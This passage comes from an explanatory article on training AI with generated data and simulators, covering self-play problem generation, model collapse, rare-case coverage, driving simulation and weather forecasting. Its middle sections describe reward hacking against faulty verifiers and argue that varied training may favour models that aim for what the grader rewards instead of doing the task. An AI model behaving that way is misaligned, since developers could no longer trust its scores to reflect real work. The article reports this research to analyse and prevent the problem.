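minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. This reward is highest when half the attempts agree, because that suggests the solver is unsure.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both improved their models' mathematics scores without any human-written problems. Absolute Zero outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But R-Zero's scores began to fall after a few rounds. As its problems became harder, the solver's most common answer, which R-Zero treated as correct, was wrong more often, so the training data became less accurate.

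More attempts would not solve this. Suppose the solver gets a problem right 40% of the time but makes the same mistake 45% of the time. With enough attempts, the mistake will almost always win the vote. The solver is then rewarded for repeating it, and the proposer earns 0.9 out of 1 for setting the problem. R-Zero therefore rewards the proposer for finding problems on which a vote is least reliable.

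Absolute Zero avoids these false answers, but only for problems whose answers a program can check. Even among those, it trains only on the kinds of problem its proposer can generate, and the proposer's reward depends on how difficult the problems are, not on whether they are useful or resemble rare real-world situations.

### Faulty scoring rules

An agent that practises against a faulty verifier can learn reward hacking, because training makes each shortcut that passes more likely in later attempts. If DeepSeek's trip verifier failed to check that each hotel was in the right city, for example, an agent could ignore location and pass more often than one that searched properly.

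Programming tasks taken from real pull requests can have similar faults, so using human work does not guarantee a sound scoring rule. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a task about commit hashes, the long codes that identify versions of a program. The written request requires a check of the full hash, but the test accepts the first seven characters. In another task, the request names the file to change and the exact text to replace, so the agent has nothing to work out. MiniMax has a model compare each task's description with its tests and fill in missing information.

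Developers often check only that a task can be solved. *Tev* (2026) lists several systems that generate command-line tasks and remove the unsolvable ones. Another system, TMAX, skips this check and lets reinforcement learning drop the tasks that no attempt solves. Neither approach would catch the faulty trip verifier, since the student would solve that task easily. To find such faults, a developer has to test the verifier on wrong answers as well as right ones, as DeepSeek did with its programming-contest tests.

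### Environments that resemble one another

A developer can generate thousands of environments and still cover only a few kinds of work. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) argues that most coding environments depend on existing GitHub repositories, which makes it hard to cover the skills a programmer needs in a balanced way. *Tev* points out that most generated coding tasks are also no larger than one pull request or one command-line session, and that they can't be more complex than their tests can check. Even a large number of such tasks gives an agent little practice at running a month-long project.

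Rules that make tasks easier to check can also make them more alike. In the O\*NET-based tasks in *K2-Horizon*, the user's request has to contain every name, date and identification number that the agent will need. This prevents impossible tasks, but an agent trained only on such requests would never practise noticing that a customer had forgotten to give an account number. Likewise, if simulated tools always reply promptly, the agent gets no practice with unstable servers, which were the reason the developers simulated the tools. Developers can program such failures into an environment, but only the ones they anticipate.

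To vary the tasks, some developers take subjects from outside the model that generates them, such as the occupations in O\*NET or the document collections in *DR Tulu 2*. These include subjects the model might not produce on its own. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a system that generates websites from finite-state machines, which are fixed lists of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A program can then check exactly which state an agent has reached, even on a site with no real counterpart.

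### Why variety is a mixed good

More varied environments help agents learn general skills, but they may also encourage agents to aim for a high score instead of doing the task. Whether a habit spreads during reinforcement learning depends partly on how common it is at the start. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), if a share π of attempts shows some behaviour, and those attempts have an average advantage Ā, one batch of training increases the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

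Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose that attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than those without it. Advantages within a group average zero, so Ā equals (1 − π)g, and the change is proportional to π(1 − π)g. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts therefore grows about 25 times faster than one that appears in 1% of them. A rare habit spreads slowly at first, then much faster if it keeps earning rewards.

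*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. More varied training may create one such pressure by favouring strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, where a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that.

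A simplified example shows how variety could have this effect. If a developer splits 10,000 batches of training evenly among ten environments, each gets 1,000, which gives the agent time to learn tricks that work only there. With 10,000 environments, each gets a single batch, so the agent has almost no chance to learn a trick that works in only one of them. In both cases, all 10,000 batches reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

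Many of these general strategies are what developers want, such as reading instructions carefully and checking the result of each command. But guessing how the scoring works can also help on every task, because even tasks as different as booking a flight and repairing software are scored. Faulty verifiers make this worse, because an agent that looks for gaps in the scoring will find some. Perfect verifiers would remove the advantage of looking for gaps, but developers still couldn't tell whether an agent cares about the task or the score, since both would lead to the same behaviour in training. The difference might appear only when the agent works without a grader, or with one that is easier to fool.

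Reducing variety would be a poor solution, because DeepSeek's training on search and code alone did not help with other tools. Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can instead measure how often a model reasons about its grader. The *Beam* formula suggests that this starting rate matters, because a rarer habit takes longer to spread.

The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.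 Both experiments compared stages of training rather than narrow and varied training, so neither directly tests whether variety encourages reward-seeking.

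## Why generated data loses rare cases, and what prevents it

A generator learns from examples, so it is best at reproducing cases that were common in its training data. Developers who want to cover the long tail need the cases that were least common in that data. Any finite set of samples also leaves out some rare cases by chance, and a model trained on that set gets no examples of them.

### A case that appears once in 10,000

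Suppose a case appears in 1 in 10,000 real examples, and a generator reproduces this frequency exactly. If a developer draws 10,000 samples, the probability that none contains the case is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

Now suppose that each new model trains only on the previous model's samples and learns their frequencies exactly. If the case is missing from one set, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens. If the original data contains λ examples of the case, the probability that it has vanished by round k is

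exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The formula assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events. With 10,000 samples per round, it gives these probabilities:

| Round | Case starting at 1 in 10,000 | Case starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

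The time it takes to lose a case is roughly proportional to the number of examples at the start.

A developer who tracked only the total share of rare material would not notice the loss. In the job with 1,000 unusual kinds of case, each turning up once in 10,000 occasions, about 730 kinds would be gone after five rounds. The other 270 would still make up about a tenth of the data on average, because each would be nearly four times as common as before.

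Neural networks do not keep exact tallies like this. They can produce a case missing from their training data, but also things that do not exist.

### Where the concern came from

Most of the public concern about model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). The researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of its data, from late collapse, in which its output becomes narrow and barely resembles the original data. Sampling error is the main cause, but models also make errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly or because training does not find the best fit. These errors can build up over generations.

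For their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the predictions. They continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token, so lower is better.

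The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, the perplexity of later models rose by 20 to 28 points, meaning they predicted text less well. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models became only slightly worse. The generated text became concentrated on sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but it also included more and more sequences that the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

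Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This probably made unusual text disappear faster than ordinary sampling would have, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely continuation.

### Keeping the real data

Developers do not normally delete their real data after training a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using generated data in each round: replacing the existing data with it, or adding it to everything collected so far.

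The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Each model then generates T new answers, with fresh noise, for later models to learn from. If the new answers replace the old ones, the expected test error after n rounds is

E_replace = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

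If they accumulate alongside the old ones, it is

E_accumulate = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When newly generated data replaces the old data, each model keeps the previous model's squared error and adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates instead, the batch added in round i is only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its starting value with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

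If the developer discards the real examples but generates a larger set each round, the error still grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of n. Having more data therefore explains only part of the benefit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on TinyStories. The models got worse each round when generated data replaced the earlier data, but their error stayed steady or fell when it was added to the earlier data. OpenAI's models had written the "real" data in this test. Accumulating data also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules.

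Accumulation was less successful for images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A limit on the average error does not guarantee that a model keeps its rare cases. Accumulation preserves every original example but dilutes it. If a case makes up 1 in 10,000 of the original examples and never appears in nine rounds of generated data, each as large as the original dataset, it falls to 1 in 100,000 of the total.

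### Why more samples stop helping

Even one round of generation can limit what a student learns. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied data that follows a power law, in which the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to i^(−β). Word frequencies are a familiar example. A generator trained on T₀ real examples has seen only the more common items, so its output lacks the rarer ones.

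Ordinary generation settings also remove rare cases. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens at each step, and a low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose one token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a single other token has all the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the rare token's probability falls to about 1 in 100 million.

If a student then trains on T generated examples, its error on real data scales as

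E ≈ T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

The developer can shrink the first term by generating more data, but the second depends only on how much real data the generator was trained on. If β is 1.5, c is 1/3. Ignoring constant factors, a generator trained on a million real examples then gives an error of 0.02 with a million generated examples and 0.015 with eight million. No amount of generated data brings the error below 0.01, whereas eight million real examples would give 0.005.

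Adding real data removes this limit, but a small share has an effect only after many examples. In the simplest version of the theory, where each item has one right answer, progress resumes once the mixture contains about as many real examples as the generator learned from. If 1% of the mixture is real and the generator learned from a million examples, the student needs about 100 million examples in total.

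Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Random pairs rarely have a large common divisor. Models trained on another model's answers stopped improving and never learned some divisors that models trained on correct answers later learned.

### Disagreements about collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object mainly that the most alarming experiments do not resemble practice, where real data remains available after each model is trained, datasets have been growing, and developers have become better at filtering them. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in average error to the disappearance of rare data.

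These definitions can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment, the error of a model that generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use the term only for an error that keeps growing, took the result as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

The definition matters especially for speed. In the simple model with exact frequencies, the number of rounds until only one kind of case remains grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. This takes thousands of rounds with 10,000 samples and would be imperceptibly slow with trillions of tokens. But a case that appears once in the original data will probably vanish within two rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but think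 it is unclear how much or how fast.

The evidence from pretraining is mixed too. According to a theory called strong model collapse, even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from more data. Kang and colleagues cite a share of 1%, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1%. But when Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, every mixture of web and generated text had a lower projected loss than web text alone. Rephrased text, unlike the invented textbooks, showed no sign of collapse. However, their student models trained on only one round of generated text, and average loss can hide what happens to rare cases.

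### How much real data is enough

If each round includes fresh real examples, a lost case can return. Suppose again that a case appears once in 10,000 real examples and each round uses 10,000 examples. If all of them are real, the case is missing from 37% of rounds. In the long run, it is missing from about 42% of rounds if half the examples are real and half come from the previous model, and from 67% if only a tenth are real.

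By this calculation, a 50% share of real data protects a rare case almost as well as 100%, but a 10% share does not. Shumailov and colleagues found 10% nearly sufficient because they measured average performance. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough, and concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

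A category can also keep its numbers while its contents change, so a developer who only counts examples can miss the change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image models on pictures of clothing and accessories for six rounds, mixing fresh real images with the previous model's output. They added noise to some of the generated images. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, and had also made images of actual bags less typical.

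### Different models, similar answers

Generated data can lack variety even when no model has trained on another's output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar they were on a scale where 1 means identical.

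The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Using several models did not solve the problem, because the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases. The researchers suggest that shared training data, or training on other models' output, might explain the overlap, but they did not test this.

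*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. The original study compared the scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

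Counting ideas shows the effect more directly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Among answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. The answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tested.

Nobody knows how much more varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. The critics tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

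This sameness makes large datasets less useful than a developer might expect from their size. If 80% of answers contain the same idea, 8,000 of 10,000 generated examples will repeat it.

### Ways to add variety

Developers can keep rare cases from being lost by chance if they choose the subjects themselves instead of leaving the choice to the generator. If one of 10,000 real documents is about a rare case, having a model rewrite each document once is certain to reach it, while sampling 10,000 subjects at random would miss it 37% of the time. The rewrite must also preserve the unusual content. Shumailov and colleagues also started from real passages, but they trained their models on predicted continuations, which drifted towards common text. Staying close to real documents may help explain why rephrased web pages did better than invented textbooks in tests by Kang and colleagues, though the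 two also differed in format.

Another option is to give the generator a persona or ask it for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such prompts. The most effective one gave the model the persona of a poet known for surprising imagery. It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure of how many independent ways their embeddings vary, from 43.7 to 120.2. Within a single model, effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9.

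The effect on ideas was smaller. Under the best prompts, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers that the researchers' labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet persona, but this change was not statistically significant. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been in the wording. A large set of different personas might increase variety more than a single poet persona.

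Asking for several answers at once may bring out ideas that a model rarely gives first. In the test with metaphors about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered a list of metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 different comparisons in the responses, 26 appeared only in the lists. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had not asked for lists, and most of the lists came from five of the 15 models.

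A developer can also ask the model for the probability of each answer and keep some of the unlikely ones. But the model generates these probabilities as text, and they may be wrong. The developer can check them by asking for a single answer many times and counting how often each answer appears.

Changing how the generator picks its words seems to help less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method designed to increase variety, and 61% of pairs of outputs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because the original human evaluations of min-p did not show that it increases variety.

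If a developer can name a rare category, the simplest remedy is to generate more examples of it. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains one example of a rare case, adding 100 more raises the case's frequency to about 1 in 100. A student model may then predict the case 100 times too often. A medical model, for example, could diagnose a rare disease from symptoms that usually have an ordinary cause. Giving every example of the case, old and new, about a hundredth of the normal weight would correct the frequency but also remove most of the extra training on the case. The developer can instead teach the rare skill in a separate stage, as the AlphaGeometry team did when it fine-tuned its model on the 9% of proofs with auxiliary constructions.

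Oversampling corrects the number of examples but not their variety. If all 100 examples are variations on one real record, the student may learn that record's accidental details as if they defined the category. The bags in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are another reason to compare the examples with typical real ones as well as count them.

Filtering for novelty, which means discarding examples too similar to those already kept, can reduce repetition, but the similarity scores are crude. Suppose a new idea has a 20% chance of being wrongly judged too similar each time it is compared with a different one. If the comparisons are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing ten of them. Real comparisons are not independent, but the example shows how a strict filter can reduce variety by rejecting new ideas.

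Novelty filters can also select for mistakes, since an invented fact may resemble nothing else in the dataset. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the models produced less suitable continuations and perplexity doubled. A developer therefore needs an accuracy verifier as well as a novelty filter.

A verifier that is itself a model can also narrow the data. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. A judge that consistently scores one of several good answers highest will remove the others from the training set.

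Using generators from different developers may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports this, but the benefit depends on how much the models actually differ.

### Cases the generator has no basis for

These methods change how often a generator produces cases it can already produce. They can't make it produce a case with a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. A case with a tiny probability may eventually appear, but someone still has to recognise it among the mistakes.

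A generator can describe a case that is absent from its training data by combining things it has learned separately. For example, if it has learned about floods and about hospital power supplies, it can describe a flooded hospital losing power.

The model has no similar basis for a drug reaction caused by an undiscovered mechanism. If a developer asks for 1,000 reports of reactions to a new drug, the model will probably base them on the known effects of similar drugs. One report might happen to be right, but neither the model nor a judge with the same information could tell which. The missing information has to come from an outside source, such as new patient records, an experiment or, where scientists know the underlying laws, a physics simulator.

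## Simulating rare physical events: driving, weather and medicine

A simulator can produce cases that nobody has recorded, and it can make rare cases common. A model can then train on a rare case many times, and a developer can estimate how often the finished system will fail at it. The developer needs to correct this estimate because the simulator has changed how often the case occurs.

### Weighting simulated cases

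Suppose a self-driving car meets a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway once per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles to see 30 cases. A simulator that produces the situation once per 1,000 miles needs only 30,000 miles. This makes the situation 100,000 times too common, so each case gets a weight of 0.00001 to correct for it.

If the car crashes in 6 of the 30 cases, the estimated crash rate is 6 × 0.00001 / 30,000 per mile, or one crash per 500 million miles. Without the weights, the estimate would be one crash per 5,000 miles.

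This method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in the world and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Then

P(crash) = E_q[ 1(crash in x) · p(x) / q(x) ]

where E_q is the average over simulated scenarios, and 1(crash in x) is one if the car crashes and zero if it does not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. A scenario that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

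Different scenarios usually need different weights. Suppose one wrong-way vehicle in ten is travelling fast, but the simulator makes half of them fast to test the car harder. Each fast case then has a weight of 0.000002 and each slow one 0.000018. If all six crashes involve fast vehicles, the estimate falls to one crash per 2.5 billion miles.

The simulator cannot supply p(x), how often a situation occurs in real driving. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024), a study of self-driving tests, notes that estimating a car's true risk requires reliable data from natural driving. Even a large fleet collects little such data on the rarest events. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, enough to meet the wrong-way vehicle about twice. With only two cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one per 28 million miles to one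 per 830 million. A million simulated cases would show very precisely how the car reacts, but the crash rate would still be uncertain by a factor of 30.

A developer also has to find the dangerous scenarios. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) trains models of other drivers on human behaviour, then searches for traffic that causes accidents. After each batch of simulations, the search shifts its sampling towards the most dangerous scenarios. It also ranks the accidents by how likely they would be in normal traffic, which separates plausible ones from contrived ones.

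### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true rate of a once-in-10,000-years event, so it is hard to check whether weighting gives the right result. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator's rates in place of the true ones. They ran PlaSim, a climate model that needs little computing power, 50,000 times and counted the extreme heatwaves over France and the US Midwest. Then they tried to recover the same rates from only 400 runs.

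The 400 simulations ran in parallel through July. At intervals, an AI forecaster trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output predicted which were heading for a heatwave. The algorithm copied those runs, stopped others, and adjusted the runs' statistical weights to compensate. If it split a run into four, for example, each copy counted for a quarter as much as the original.

The guided runs gave accurate rates for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. With 400 ordinary runs, the estimates were accurate only up to about one in 50 years. An older version of the method, which copied whichever runs were already hottest, found no heatwaves stronger than about the one-in-100-year level, which falsely suggested an upper limit on their strength. When the AI forecaster generated 50,000 summers by itself, it got the rates wrong even for events that recur within decades. It was useful only for deciding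 which physics simulations to continue.

Lancelin and colleagues point out that they did not test how well PlaSim's rates match real-world rates. Their weights correct for the choice of runs but cannot correct mistakes in the simulator's physics, which would contribute to the sim-to-real gap.

### GigaFlow: traffic built from rules

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, a traffic simulator Apple built to train driving systems. It represents vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as shapes with a position and a speed, without camera images. Fixed rules determine how they move and when they collide. Up to 150 of them share a map, each heading for a random destination.

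One small neural network controls every road user and is trained by reinforcement learning on their combined experience. It receives rewards for reaching destinations, keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions, and penalties for offences such as running a red light. The developers used no recordings of human driving and scripted no scenarios.

Unusual situations arise because the developers gave each road user different priorities. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Each driver can see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their destinations or how reckless they are, so it has to learn to cope with surprises.

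Even so, most of the driving is routine. On a clear, straight road, the network can predict the outcome well, so each action's advantage is near zero, as it was when all of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at a problem earned the same reward. The driving network's developers discarded up to 80% of such samples, which concentrated training on the moments when a decision mattered.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, it costs under $8,000. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a busy road. After a billion simulated steps, the simulated drivers could move forward and avoid collisions but could not merge across several lanes. It took 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, for all of them to merge reliably.

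The finished system outperformed specialist systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes recorded from real traffic. On Waymax, the system had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The developers examined each collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and their system's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

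In GigaFlow itself, the system drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because every other driver in the GigaFlow test was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. Waymax gives an idea of how much this matters. Each of its scenarios covers less than 100 metres, so together they total less than 4,500 kilometres. The system had five avoidable collisions in that distance, a far higher rate than in GigaFlow. Part of the difference is due to the difficult merges and real sensor errors in the Waymax scenarios.

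Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all their work in simulation, and they state that no real-world results can be claimed until the system is transferred to a physical car. Such a car would also have to recognise other road users from its sensors, whereas GigaFlow supplies their positions directly. The benchmarks therefore measure the gap between one simulation and another, with real recordings as a partial check, and no figure exists for GigaFlow's performance on a public road.

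Other developers are working on the missing steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains drivers on simulated camera images, then adapts their vision to real ones, and reports good results on benchmarks built from real observations. Drivers that practise only with copies of themselves may also settle on conventions that people do not share, such as who gives way at a narrow gap. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of human driving to the self-play. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that a group hoping to run self-driving cars in Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce GigaFlow's approach with open software, but its models did not match Apple's.

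PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers millions of times. A separate safety layer checks each of the learned driver's planned paths for collisions. The company gives no figures for the effect of self-play on its trucks.

### The Waymo World Model: traffic learned from video

A simulator like GigaFlow contains only the kinds of object and movement that its developers programmed. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates its scenes with a neural network instead. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the camera images and lidar (laser scanner) distance measurements that its cars would record.

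Most driving simulators of this kind are trained only on a company's own recorded drives. Training on general videos lets Waymo generate events its fleet has never observed. Its demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change what Waymo's car does, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going where it actually yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles. Or they can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or snow in a tropical city. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because it starts from real footage. Long scenes are harder to simulate because quality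 tends to decline as they continue.

Learned simulators offer more variety, but their results are less certain. GigaFlow uses rules to determine whether two vehicles have collided, while a learned simulator relies on a network's predictions of how an elephant reacts to a car or how a lidar beam scatters in a tornado. Videos of elephants show how they look and walk, but probably not what they do when a driverless car stops three metres away. Waymo could compare a simulation of an ordinary event with a recorded drive, but it has no such recording for the events that most need simulating.

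Waymo presents these scenes as demonstrations. It does not report how often its cars fail in them, or compare real driving before and after the cars practised them. The company's road safety record cannot isolate the effect of this practice, because it reflects all of Waymo's training, sensors and testing. A direct test would compare two versions of the driving system, one trained with the generated scenes and one without, on real rare events that neither had seen in training.

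### The cyclone experiment

Weather provides a firmer test because forecasters soon learn whether they were right. AI weather models train mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event that has never appeared in the records.

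The researchers trained FourCastNet, an AI weather forecaster, on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller dataset, they trained another version that kept all the strong cyclones but left out a random quarter of the samples. They trained each version five times from different starting parameters.

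The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The models whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the storms' growth fairly well, although they underestimated the peaks. The other models failed to forecast it. In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained with strong cyclones brought Lee's central pressure, which falls as a storm strengthens, below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The other models never forecast a pressure below 980. When the researchers started these models from a storm stronger than any in their training data, the models predicted that it would weaken.

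Ordinary tests did not reveal this, because the models trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

Sun and colleagues got a different result when they removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean. Models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also applied some of what they had learned from other regions.

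The models could apply what they had learned in one place to storms in another only if the storms worked in the same way. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, but these did not help with tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive the storms outside the tropics, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones.

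### Unprecedented here, familiar elsewhere

In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres across. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres. Yet two models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

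Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute the successes to the models having learned from similar storms that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They call this translocation, and distinguish it from extrapolation, which means working out the behaviour of a strong event from weaker ones. They found evidence of translocation but none of extrapolation. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch would have cost too much. They instead fine-tuned the models on altered data and traced which regions influenced the forecasts.

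For a forecasting model, then, an event can be unprecedented in one place but only rare worldwide. Simulated data is most needed when no similar event of that strength has happened anywhere. But it may not be enough, because the models also did poorly on some extreme rain within the global range of their training data. This was partly because neural networks tend to smooth out fine detail, which more examples would not necessarily fix.

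### Newer forecasters and broken records

Forecasting has improved since the cyclone experiment. FourCastNet makes a single forecast, while many newer systems generate an ensemble, a set of different possible futures. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 35°C and a 10% chance of reaching 45°C, the best single forecast by that measure is 36°C. If researchers look only at the days that reached 45°C, even this ideal forecast appears to miss by nine degrees. An ensemble can represent the 10% chance directly.

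*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the leading physics-based ensemble on weather over land in 2022. It measured how far each new extreme went beyond the local record for that month since 1979, and its scores penalised both false alarms and missed records. The AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range from two to ten days. Their advantage on heat grew as the record-breaking margin increased, partly because the physics ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin increased. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) supports the finding on heat.

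These results don't show that the models can extrapolate, because an event that sets a local record may still resemble events elsewhere that remained in the training data. Repeating the cyclone experiment with a modern ensemble would be a more direct test.

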